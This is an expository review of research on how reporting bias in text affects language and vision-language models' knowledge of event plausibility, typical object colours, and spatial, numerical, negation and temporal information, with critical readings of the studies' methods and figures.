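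### Impossible, unlikely and likely events

Comparing a model's scores for "murdered" and "breathing" confuses the likelihood of the event with the frequency of the word, since a common word tends to score well whatever it describes. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem by using pairs of nearly identical sentences. In its main set, both sentences in a pair contain the same words, and only their order determines who does what to whom.

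A model gets a pair right if it gives the more plausible sentence the higher score. For models that predict the next word, the score is the sum of the words' log probabilities. For BERT and RoBERTa, Kauf and colleagues hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. People rated the sentences from 1 to 7, either for how likely the event is to occur in the real world or for how common it is.

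| Example pair (plausible / implausible) | Pairs | People | MPT | GPT-J | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| The nanny tutored the boy / The boy tutored the nanny | 129 | 95% | 84% | 75% | 74% | 78% | 77% |
| The actor won the award / The actor won the battle | 395 | 99% | 93% | 89% | 88% | 91% | 86% |
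| The cop is arresting the criminal / The criminal is arresting the cop | 38 | 100% | 89% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 89% |

The models nearly always rank a possible event above an impossible one, but they are worse at ranking a likely event above an unlikely one. People are also worse at the second comparison, but by only 5 percentage points, compared with 13 to 22 for the models.

The comparison slightly favors people. Each human figure is based on an average of at least 18 ratings per sentence in the main set. In that set, Kauf and colleagues also excluded participants who didn't rate the plausible laptop-type sentences at least one point higher than the impossible ones, which makes perfect human accuracy on those pairs almost certain. The exclusion can't explain the models' difficulty with the nanny pairs, or with the award pairs, for which another team had collected the ratings.

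Reporting bias is one of the explanations that Kauf and colleagues propose. Writers mention unlikely events more often than their share, so a model may predict them about as readily as likely ones. Impossible events hardly appear in text at all, so it correctly gives them low scores. This fits the pattern, but so do several other explanations:

- The verb "buy" normally has a person or an organisation as its subject. A model can learn this from grammar and word use, and then reject the laptop without any information about how often people buy laptops. "Tutor" allows both a nanny and a boy, so this shortcut is missing.
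- With two people in the sentence, a model may lose track of who does what. This can't be the whole explanation, because the award pairs have only one person and accuracy there is still lower than for impossible events.
- The words themselves have a large effect on the scores. The scores of a sentence and its swapped version rise and fall together, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.95, while people's ratings of impossible sentences and their possible versions have a correlation of −0.29.
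- Some of the pairs are unclear. The raters thought it slightly more plausible that a dentist assisted an orderly than the reverse, although the researchers had labelled the dentist's assistance as the implausible version.

To separate reporting bias from other causes, researchers would have to count how often writers describe each unlikely event and check whether models fail most on the events that writers over-report. Kauf and colleagues did not do this. Their list of the pairs that most models got wrong gives only weak support for reporting bias, because it includes a tour guide chasing a lion, which would certainly make the news, but also a trainee teaching a craftsman, which probably wouldn't.

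The effect of model size also suggests that reporting bias does not fully explain the gap between models and people. Across seven models that predict the next word, accuracy on the nanny-type pairs rose steadily with size, but the largest, MPT with 30 billion parameters, was still 11 points below people. If boys tutoring nannies appeared in text as often as nannies tutoring boys, a closer fit to the text would not raise accuracy. At least part of the gap must therefore come from imperfect learning.

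### After post-training

One might expect post-training to help, because developers use it to bring a model's answers closer to what people want. Kauf, Chersoni and three others from the same team tested this in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024). They compared three models of 7 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

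Overall, instruction tuning did not bring the probabilities that these models assign to event descriptions closer to human judgments. On the nanny-type pairs, accuracy fell from 82% to 73% for Mistral and from 79% to 74% for Falcon, and stayed at 71% for MPT. Results for the laptop and award pairs changed by no more than three points.

Asking the models directly gave inconsistent results. The tuned Mistral judged 84% of the nanny-type pairs correctly when asked which sentence was more plausible, which is better than its string probabilities did. When it had to rate each sentence from 1 to 7, it got 61% right. With another wording, which defined plausibility and asked about a single sentence, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the main prompts. Kauf and colleagues caution that larger models might do better.

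A second experiment in the same study shows why a string's probability shouldn't be read as a fixed estimate of how common an event is, since the probability can change with context while the event's frequency stays the same. "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but makes sense after a sentence about a girl who dressed up as a canary for Halloween. In 90% to 99% of comparable items, depending on the model, "beak" or its equivalent was more probable after the helpful sentence than after an unhelpful one, such as a remark that the girl was a cute child.

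### Newer models

These tests require the probability of every word, and Kauf and colleagues noted that access to these was becoming restricted for newer models. This may be why the studies from 2025 used models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. These models are much more capable than BERT but well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the findings may not apply to those systems.

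In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) come closest to the comparison missing in 2020, between a model and counts from its own training text. They wrote 70 openings, such as "chilling a drink using", each with endings that make the event probable ("ice"), improbable ("snow"), impossible ("fire") or meaningless ("yesterday"). They measured how likely each ending was under models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. On average, every model ranked the endings in that order, from most to least likely.

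Hu and colleagues used a program that counts sequences of any length in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and found no reliable difference between the counts for probable, improbable and impossible endings. They also tested OLMo, a language model trained on the same collection. OLMo came to distinguish the three categories over the course of training, with the distinction between improbable and impossible events emerging last. A model can thus learn a ranking of events from text even when direct counts don't reveal it.

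But this is an easier problem than comparing murder with breathing. Most of the test phrases are so specific that the program finds few or no examples and falls back on shorter sequences, so the counts fail for lack of data. Writers also have no reason to over-report drinks chilled with snow. The result shows that models can fill in information missing from text, but not whether they discount events that writers over-report.

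Hu and colleagues also asked people to rate the likelihood of each event from 0 to 100. Endings that the models gave lower probabilities generally received lower ratings, even after allowing for how common the endings were. But people rated impossible and meaningless events alike, close to zero, while the models' probabilities for them varied widely. Many differences in string probability therefore don't reflect a difference in how likely people think an event is.

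Language models sometimes rate impossible events as more likely than improbable but possible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 models that had received only pretraining, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen models. They confirmed that models separate typical events from impossible ones better than from unlikely ones. They then tested harder pairs, in which the impossible word fits the topic and the unlikely word does not. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ___" could end with "medication", which is impossible but related to medicine, or "guest", which is unlikely but possible. No model did better than chance on such pairs in English, and none of the models trained on Mandarin did better than chance in Mandarin.

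Michaelov and colleagues tested ten versions of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many stages of training. Accuracy on the guest-and-medication pairs never rose above chance at any size, and if anything the larger versions got worse with more training. On the other comparisons, accuracy generally improved with training, and the larger versions scored best by the end.

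Reporting bias is an unlikely cause, because news stories don't describe medication discovering cures. The models also give higher scores to common words and to words that fit the topic. Either tendency could raise the score of "murdered" in a sentence about a person, even if murders aren't overrepresented in the text. Michaelov and colleagues used only 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs per test, and covered only one kind of impossibility, in which a thing does what only a living being can do. Still, their result is a good reason not to attribute every implausible ranking to reporting bias.

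A model can also give a possible event a low score even when it contains the relevant information. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (*Is This Just Fantasy?*, 2025) examined the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a sentence. They took pairs of sentences, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event, subtracted one sentence's numbers from the other's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. The average is a direction inside the model that separates the two categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

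In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method did as well as or better than sentence probability on new sentences for every pair of categories tested. The advantage remained on difficult pairs from the same source as Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences. Results were less clear in smaller models, where sentence probability did better on some comparisons.

Lepori and colleagues also used both kinds of information from one model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, to predict how many people would call an event possible:

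| Someone is about to ... | From internal directions | From sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

A language model gives nearly the same probability to a sentence about going five hours without sleep as to one about going five years, while directions in the model's internal numbers follow people's answers fairly well. These examples were selected, but across three sets of human judgments, the directions also predicted people's answers better overall than sentence probability did. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that changing the internal numbers along these directions changes the text a model produces, which suggests that the model uses the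 information.

In 2020, Shwartz and Choi compared models with estimates of how often things happen, whereas the later studies judge accuracy by people's ratings or the researchers' own labels. This makes little difference for clouds and sleepless years, but it could make a large difference for murders and plane crashes. People who judge by the examples that come to mind may make the same mistakes as a model that learned from the news. Close agreement between the model and their ratings would then hide the bias.

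## The colours of ordinary objects and the effect of model size

Colour is a better test in this respect, because people learn the colour of bananas by looking at them, not by reading about them. Text about colour still has reporting bias. According to *The World of an Octopus*, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. Yet people largely agree on typical colours. In *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language*, Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021) asked 11 people for the colours of familiar things and kept the 109 things on which at least eight of them agreed. All 11 gave the same answer for 60 of these.

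Between 2020 and 2022, several studies used colour to test whether language models reflect how text describes objects or how the objects actually look. The early studies concluded that models reflect the text, and one also found that larger models do no better. A later study of much larger models found the reverse.

### Answers taken from Wikipedia

Shwartz and Choi collected Wikipedia sentences in which one of 11 colour words describes a noun, hid the colour, and had BERT and RoBERTa fill the gap. The large version of BERT restored the original word in 56.4% of the test sentences. After further training on almost 1.2 million sentences of the same kind, it restored 70.1%. Always choosing the noun's most common colour in the training sentences would score 35.8%.

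Shwartz and Choi called this result encouraging because they thought the models had been confusing similar but incompatible values, such as one colour with another, and that more exposure to the "truth" could correct this. But the test treats whatever Wikipedia's writers happened to mention as the truth, so a model can raise its score by learning their bias. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that these mentions favour the unusual and include oddities like "blue cat". After the extra training, the large versions of both models ranked green first for "The ___ banana is tasty". Green was also the most common colour for bananas in the training sentences.

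Some of the improvement probably came from learning that the gap needed a colour, rather than from learning the colours of particular objects. Before the extra training, the correct colour was on average the large BERT's 40th choice. Since there were only 11 colours, the model must have ranked many non-colour words above the correct one.

### Answers taken from people

*The World of an Octopus*, by Paik and colleagues, avoids this problem by using people's judgements. For its Color Dataset, or CoDa, paid online workers rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings into shares and averaged them. The shares are not real frequencies, since carrots come out as only 80% orange, but the order of the colours is more reliable.

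The objects fall into three groups: 198 have a single typical colour, such as carrots; 208 have two to four, such as apples; and 115 come in any colour, such as shirts. In Google Books, a colour word directly precedes 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects, 9.7% of mentions in the middle group and 20.3% in the any-colour group, an increase that the maxim of quantity predicts.

The colour that most often precedes an object in the books matches people's first choice for 36.3% of objects. The best small models did about the same, with 37.6% for RoBERTa, 36.1% for GPT-2 and 31.8% for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Their rankings of the colours also correlated more strongly with the word counts (about 0.63 on average) than with people's judgments (about 0.42). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

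The accuracy figures overstate how well the models do. Paik and colleagues tried several wordings of the question (ten, according to Liu and colleagues) and, for each object, kept the one whose answer agreed best with people. Ten independent random guesses among 11 colours would include the right one 61% of the time. A model's answers to similar questions are not independent, so the advantage from choosing the best wording is smaller than this, but still large. When Liu and colleagues used one fixed wording, RoBERTa got only 7.3% right, slightly below the 9.1% expected from chance.

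Paik and colleagues also reported that models amplify the bias for objects with few typical colours, but this is an average over 14 models, some of them tiny. For single-colour objects, the best version of RoBERTa had a correlation of 0.48 with people's judgments, compared with 0.42 for the word counts, so it reduced the bias even though its first choices were no more accurate. But RoBERTa had the same choice of wordings in this comparison.

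### Shapes, materials and a weak test of size

In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to shape, material, relative size and which things appear together. The answers in their data set, ViComTe, come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and properties.

Visual Genome's labels on photographs also provide a check on CoDa, whose workers judged colours from memory. For single-colour objects, the most common colour in Visual Genome matches the workers' first choice 80.2% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the most common colour in Wikipedia. For penguins, Wikipedia's most common colour is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species.

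Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger models do not have more visual common sense. They based this on two pairs of models, the base and large versions of BERT and of Oscar, which learned from images as well as text. The large BERT has about three times as many parameters as the base version. The accuracies were:

| Property | BERT base | BERT large | Oscar base | Oscar large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
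| Colour | 11.7% | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.1% |
| Shape | 6.7% | 28.4% | 53.0% | 38.1% |
| Material | 30.0% | 35.7% | 43.3% | 40.5% |

The larger BERT did better than the smaller one on all three properties, while the larger Oscar did worse than its smaller version. Zhang and colleagues then used training examples to optimise the wording of the questions for each model. With these questions, the larger BERT was still ahead on shape and material but fell behind on colour, scoring 30.3% against the smaller model's 47.4%. However, its colour results are identical to those in the first test, including the standard deviation. Either the optimisation changed nothing for this one model and property, or the results were copied from the wrong row. The evidence that size doesn't help therefore comes mostly from Oscar, and the results for BERT, the text-only model, lean towards size helping.

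### Much larger models

Liu and colleagues repeated the CoDa test on Google's T5 and PaLM model families and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The largest model had 540 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the RoBERTa model that Paik and colleagues tested. They gave each model the words "It is known that most bananas have the color", or the same words with another object, and compared the probabilities of the 11 colours as the next word. In some runs, they first included five completed examples with other objects.

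| Source | Parameters | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples | Correlation with word counts, five examples | Correlation with people, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in books | – | 36.3% | – | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3 ada | 0.35 billion | 17.9% | 20.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 27.6% | 28.8% | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 33.6% | 42.4% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
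| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 55.5% | 63.1% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 29.6% | 43.8% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 34.2% | 58.2% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 42.6% | 64.9% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

(OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its models, so those are outside estimates.)

The difference is greatest for objects with one typical colour, where reporting bias should do the most harm. Word counts give the right colour for 43.9% of these objects. With five examples, GPT-3 davinci gets 82.3% right and the largest PaLM gets 80.8%. These scores may be too low. Liu and colleagues checked ten of PaLM's errors, chosen at random, and found only one clear mistake, red for picnic baskets. The others included yellow for mangoes, which CoDa lists as orange, and black for scorpions, which CoDa lists as brown.

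The last two columns of the table show how the larger models' answers changed. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares two rankings of the same n colours:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a colour's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. An invented example with four colours shows why the two correlations can diverge. Suppose the order for bananas is green, yellow, brown, purple in text, and yellow, green, brown, purple among people.

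| Model | Its order | Correlation with text | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | green, purple, brown, yellow | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Medium | green, yellow, brown, purple | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Large | yellow, green, brown, purple | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The small model has yet to learn that bananas are not purple. This fact matches both word counts and people's judgements, so learning it raises both correlations. The only improvement left is then to rank yellow above green, which brings the model closer to people's judgements and further from the word counts. The GPT-3 results with five examples fit this pattern. The correlation with word counts rises and then levels off, while the correlation with people's judgements keeps rising and overtakes it. In PaLM, the correlation with word counts falls slightly from the smallest version onwards.

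Without examples, however, the correlation with word counts keeps rising with size in both families, to 0.65 for davinci and 0.66 for the largest PaLM. The correlations with people are lower, at 0.53 and 0.44 in the fuller of the paper's tables, so the large models' full rankings still resemble the text more, although their first choices are more accurate than the word counts. The five examples probably did not teach the models the colours of hundreds of other objects, because the smallest GPT-3 gained less than three percentage points from them. More likely, they made it clearer that the question was about typical colours, and only the larger models had learned enough to answer it.

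The GPT-3 models also differed in more than size. Davinci's training text was almost two years more recent than that of the smaller models, so PaLM probably gives a cleaner comparison of the effect of size. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 44.3% without examples, more than the largest PaLM, which suggests that the training text or method matters too.

### How a model could learn an unstated colour

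Liu and colleagues leave open how the large models learned the right answers. The models may have learned from words further apart. The word counts cover only phrases of two or three words with the colour before the object, so they miss long descriptions of ripening fruit and plain statements such as "bananas are yellow". A large model may have memorised such plain statements, in which case it learned a norm that writers do state, but in a form that the counts exclude. Liu and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the models' training text. They think it unlikely that the models had seen the CoDa answers themselves, since davinci's training text ended before the data set came out.

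Another possibility is that larger models learn to treat sentences about "most" bananas differently from sentences about one in a fruit bowl. When Liu and colleagues changed the word "most" in the question, davinci's accuracy without examples changed with it:

| Question about ... | Share of answers naming the typical colour |
|---|---|
| most bananas | 55.5% |
| all bananas | 49.9% |
| bananas | 46.3% |
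| some bananas | 27.3% |
| few bananas | 22.5% |
| no bananas | 14.0% |

Bananas are used here as an example of all 521 objects. The fall is mostly correct behaviour, because a sentence about the colour of few bananas shouldn't end with "yellow". RoBERTa, by contrast, ranked green first even after "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color". The large model distinguished two contexts that the small one confused. This doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model could also have memorised sentences that begin with "most".

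An experiment by Norlund and colleagues comes closer to separating direct from indirect evidence, although on a small model. BERT named the typical colour for 25.2% of their 109 objects, while people averaged 93.7%. After further training on 4.7 million image captions, without the images, BERT reached 72.4%. The researchers then repeated the training without the captions that contained both a word for one of the objects and a colour word, about 6% of the total. BERT still reached 46.0%, so more than two-fifths of the improvement remained.

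The captions helped BERT without naming an object and its colour together. Norlund and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned some colours through synonyms that their filter missed. It may also have learned the colours from its original training text and needed the captions only to use that knowledge.

Colour may be an unusually easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* reports that larger models do not make up for other things that image captions leave out, but it excludes colour because models can combine a colour and an object they know separately. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model that knows "black" from one can apply it to the other. This explains how a model could recognise a yellow banana in a picture after reading mostly about green ones, but not how a text-only model could work out that bananas are usually yellow, which requires some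 evidence about bananas.

This case suggests only that larger models can recover a norm that writers seldom mention directly, if the text contains other evidence for it. Liu and colleagues tested a single property, and their accuracy measure requires a model to identify only the most typical colour. A model can know that most bananas are yellow without knowing whether 5% or 30% are green, but it needs knowledge of amounts to compare how often murders and breaths occur. Other sensory properties may also be harder to learn from text. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites research in which the relations between colour words inside text-only models resembled human perception, but also a study in which such models matched people's ratings best on non-sensory features.

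### What images add

Paik and colleagues thought that images could make up for what writers leave out. They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP can't fill gaps in sentences, so they trained a small network on 311 of the objects to predict colours from each model's internal numbers, then tested it on other objects. The predictions from CLIP had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's judgments, compared with 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2.

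But models like CLIP also learn from different text. Captions describe what is visible, so they may contain more about colour than books or encyclopedias do. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of BERT on the captions that Oscar had learned from, without the pictures. It matched CoDa better than ordinary BERT did, and Oscar did better still, so both the captions and the images seem to help.

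Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, found less benefit from images. On the 109 objects, a model trained with images did best, but a text-only BERT with extra training on captions and questions about images came second, ahead of two other models trained with images. On a larger test that included parts and materials, neither kind of model had a clear advantage. The researchers tested all the models without pictures, which may have disadvantaged those that normally receive them. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), a later study of text-only training, found that text describing the visual world was crucial for later visual tasks, but that the benefit of adding more of it soon levelled off.

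Norlund and colleagues' filtered captions give a more direct measure, because the model could not read an object's colour in them. Adding the images raised accuracy from 46.0% to 54.1%. Accuracy rose to 73.3% when the model first used CLIP to generate a numerical stand-in for a picture of the object. The 73.3% figure is less direct, because CLIP had already learned from other captions, which Norlund and colleagues did not filter.

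Recent models that accept images sometimes make the opposite mistake and name an object's typical colour when the image doesn't show it. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, showed five models line drawings of familiar objects and asked what colour the object in the image was. When the drawing had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour in 15% to 25% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. None of the models invented colours for plain shapes such as pentagons, which have no usual colour. When the researchers filled in 20% of an object with its usual colour, all five models gave that colour for most objects, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time.

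These models have evidently learned typical colours well enough to give them as answers even when a picture shows a different colour. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) is consistent with this, since most models got only around 30% of colour questions right on images that contradict common sense. That score alone doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were the usual colour. Both tests also used models that learned from pictures, so they can't show how much a current model would know about colour from text alone.

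## What image captions leave out

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, by Amita Kamath and colleagues, covers four kinds of information that hardly appear in text: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. The researchers argue that people leave these out when they caption pictures, and that vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, therefore reason badly about them. For example, someone who posts a photo from a sports ground is more likely to write "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field".

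### Why caption writers leave things out

The researchers explain most of the omissions with Grice's maxims:

- **Position.** "A cat left of a dog" may be accurate, but it gives one animal undue importance and doesn't make clear whose left the writer means. "A cat and a dog" avoids both problems. Writers who do mention position usually locate the smaller, more movable thing relative to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".
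- **Number.** To write "six cats" instead of "a group of cats", somebody has to count them, and few readers care about the exact number.
- **Negation.** Nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat. People also take longer to process negative statements than positive ones.
- **Time.** Under a picture of a boy throwing a ball, "and after, the ball will fall" is too obvious to write. In other cases the writer doesn't know what happened next, and Grice's maxim of quality tells speakers not to claim things without evidence.

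People caption a picture differently when the reader has a particular question. If the reader has just adopted the cat in the picture, for example, the caption writer would probably include more about the cat. But people who caption pictures for the web or for a research project seldom know what their readers want to find out.

### How often captions mention them

The researchers measured the omissions by searching for keywords in the training text of three open models. They used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time.

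Many keyword hits had nothing to do with the picture. "After" turned up in an advertisement for after shave lotion, and "8 x 12 inch" gave the size of a painting. The researchers therefore checked 100 hits by hand for each type and corpus, counting how many expressed the relation and showed it in the image. They then multiplied the share of captions containing a keyword by the share of genuine hits. For example, 8.8% of captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, contain a number word. The multiplication gave an estimate of 1.7%, which implies that only about 19 of the 100 sampled hits were genuine.

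| Keyword share → estimated true share | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3% → 0.1% | 3.7% → 3.7% | 5.8% → 4.7% | 3.3% → 2.2% |
| Number | 8.8% → 1.7% | 10.8% → 10.4% | 12.4% → 6.0% | 28.8% → 16.8% |
| Negation | 0.8% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.1% | 5.2% → 1.4% | 6.0% → 3.2% |
| Time | 0.9% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.7% → 0.6% | 2.9% → 0.3% |

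COCO is a set of photographs captioned by paid workers who were instructed not to describe the past or the future. In LAION, 2% of captions contain the word "blue". LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are open models that answer questions about images.

Hand-checking removes false hits, but it can't find captions that express the same thing in other words. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott searched for a longer list of negative words in *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) and found them in 0.54% of COCO captions, compared with the 0.2% for "not" and "n't". In Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, "no" and "without" were almost twice as common as "not" and "n't" together. Negation is still rare even with the longer list. *Know "No" Better* (2025) also reports that the negative captions in CLIP's training data often don't match their pictures.

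The most important word for position in captions may be "background". In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found it in 0.84% of LAION captions, four times as many as all the spatial prepositions they studied combined. Many of these captions only describe the background itself, such as a plain red one, but others say that there are flowers behind two people. When the researchers asked two CLIP models which of two objects was "behind" the other, the models were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the captions said "in the background" instead, they were right 67% of the time. Because the pictures and the models stayed the same, this is some of the better evidence that frequency in captions matters, though it covers only one word.

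### How well the models reason

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* uses four tests. The spatial test has 412 photographs of an object on, under, left of or right of a piece of furniture. The counting test has 507 images, each with between two and ten objects. The negation test has 800 items that check whether a model understands that something lacks a property, and the time-order test has 200 items about before and after. Pairs of expert annotators got every item right.

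| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP, smallest | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| The same, with translated captions | 27.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 28.4% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
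| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 98.5% | 84.6% | 46.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, does worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not" and picks the properties the picture actually has. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) calls this affirmation bias.

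The researchers report that the ten open models are on average 54 points behind people. Six of the ten are versions of OpenCLIP, an older type of model, and these are 64 points behind. The four models that generate text are 40 points behind, so the overall average depends a lot on the OpenCLIP models.

The link between captions and scores is also weaker than the averages suggest. Molmo's training data mentions position about half as often as LLaVA's, yet Molmo does much better on position. The researchers point out that Molmo also learned from coordinates that mark objects in images, which the keyword counts leave out. Models like LLaVA and Molmo contain a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, where "before" and "after" are common. This may be why they do fairly well on time although their training captions hardly mention it.

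### Larger models, more data and other languages

To test whether scale would solve the problem, the researchers compared 32 OpenCLIP models. The training sets ranged from 80 million to 2 billion captioned images, and the models saw between 3 and 34 billion examples in training. More computing power did not reduce errors on position or time, and it barely reduced the error rate on negation, which stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate a model would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people. Counting is also the most common of the four in LAION, and the test images originally came from OpenCLIP's training data.

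The researchers conclude that scale alone cannot overcome the bias, though they acknowledge that such trends could break down at much larger scales. One exception in their table is LLaVA-1.5, whose larger version beats the smaller one on position by 24 points. This comparison covers only two models, but size may help once the training data mentions position often enough.

A model that also learned from captions translated into English did worse than one trained without them on everything except negation. The researchers infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things. The evidence for this is weak because they did not count keywords in the translated captions. Counting accuracy also fell from 43.4% to 23.3%, so the two models probably differed in more than the languages of their captions.

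*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that Dutch and German image captions, like English ones, contain negations. Speakers of all three languages described a man with two prosthetic legs as having no legs. According to *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions* (2023), this line of work found no significant differences in negation between the three languages. They are closely related, however, so the finding may not extend to other languages.

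Models with undisclosed training data did best, and several were nearly perfect on position. Without that data, it is unclear whether scale, better captions or something else made the difference. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so today's models may do better still.

### Asking for what is missing

If writers omit this information only because nobody asked for it, they should include it when asked. To test this, the researchers paid workers to caption the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions, then counted by hand how many captions contained each kind of information.

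| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo, Molmo's captions (asks for counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (ask for all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The researchers say the LLaVA and PixMo instructions produced two to three times more counting and spatial language. In these figures, spatial language rose by that much, but counting less than doubled. The new instructions produced the largest changes, raising the number of captions with negation from 2 to 52 and the number mentioning time from 2 to 44. Asking for longer captions doesn't have this effect. When workers had to write at least 50 words about each of 50 images, 10 captions mentioned position and 25 gave a number, but none contained negation or mentioned time.

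This shows that people can easily express these things but normally choose not to. The researchers could not afford to collect enough captions to test whether training on them would improve a model's reasoning. Instead, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced. The model's counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary training data.

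The improvement over ordinary data comes to about 19 of the 507 test items. The extra examples were also questions about how many objects a picture shows, not captions written under the new instructions. The researchers did not repeat the experiment for negation or time, where those instructions had changed the captions most.

### Causes other than captions

The strongest objection is that training on more captions with spatial prepositions hardly helps. Kamath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on 4 million such captions from LAION, and its accuracy on their photographs rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%, where guessing would score 25%. A shortage of these captions therefore can't be the only problem.

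The researchers suspected that CLIP's training objective did not require it to learn position. CLIP learns by matching each image in a large batch with its own caption. If only one image in the batch shows a dog and a table, the model can find the right caption without knowing whether the dog is on the table or under it. The researchers therefore added a false caption for each image with the opposite preposition, so that the model would need position to choose correctly. CLIP then failed to fit even its training data. It narrowed the choice to the true caption and its opposite, but could not consistently tell which was true.

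Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, offer a mathematical reason. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, treated as an arrow of length one, and scores how well an image and a text match by the angle between their arrows. They prove that under certain conditions no such system can represent the basic content of images as well as any one of the following: which property belongs to which object, where objects are, or negation. In their proof, the best arrow for a picture of two objects is a combination of the arrows for each object, which does not record how the objects are arranged. Some of the conditions are debatable. One requires a text to be less similar to its own negation than to any other text, even though "a yellow coat" and "not a yellow coat" are both about coats.

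The proof also concerns perfect performance, and better data can still bring partial gains. *Know "No" Better* reports that CLIP understood negation better after part of the model was fine-tuned on generated captions containing negations. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), an adapted CLIP did better on spatial tests after training on spatial examples with deliberately misleading alternatives.

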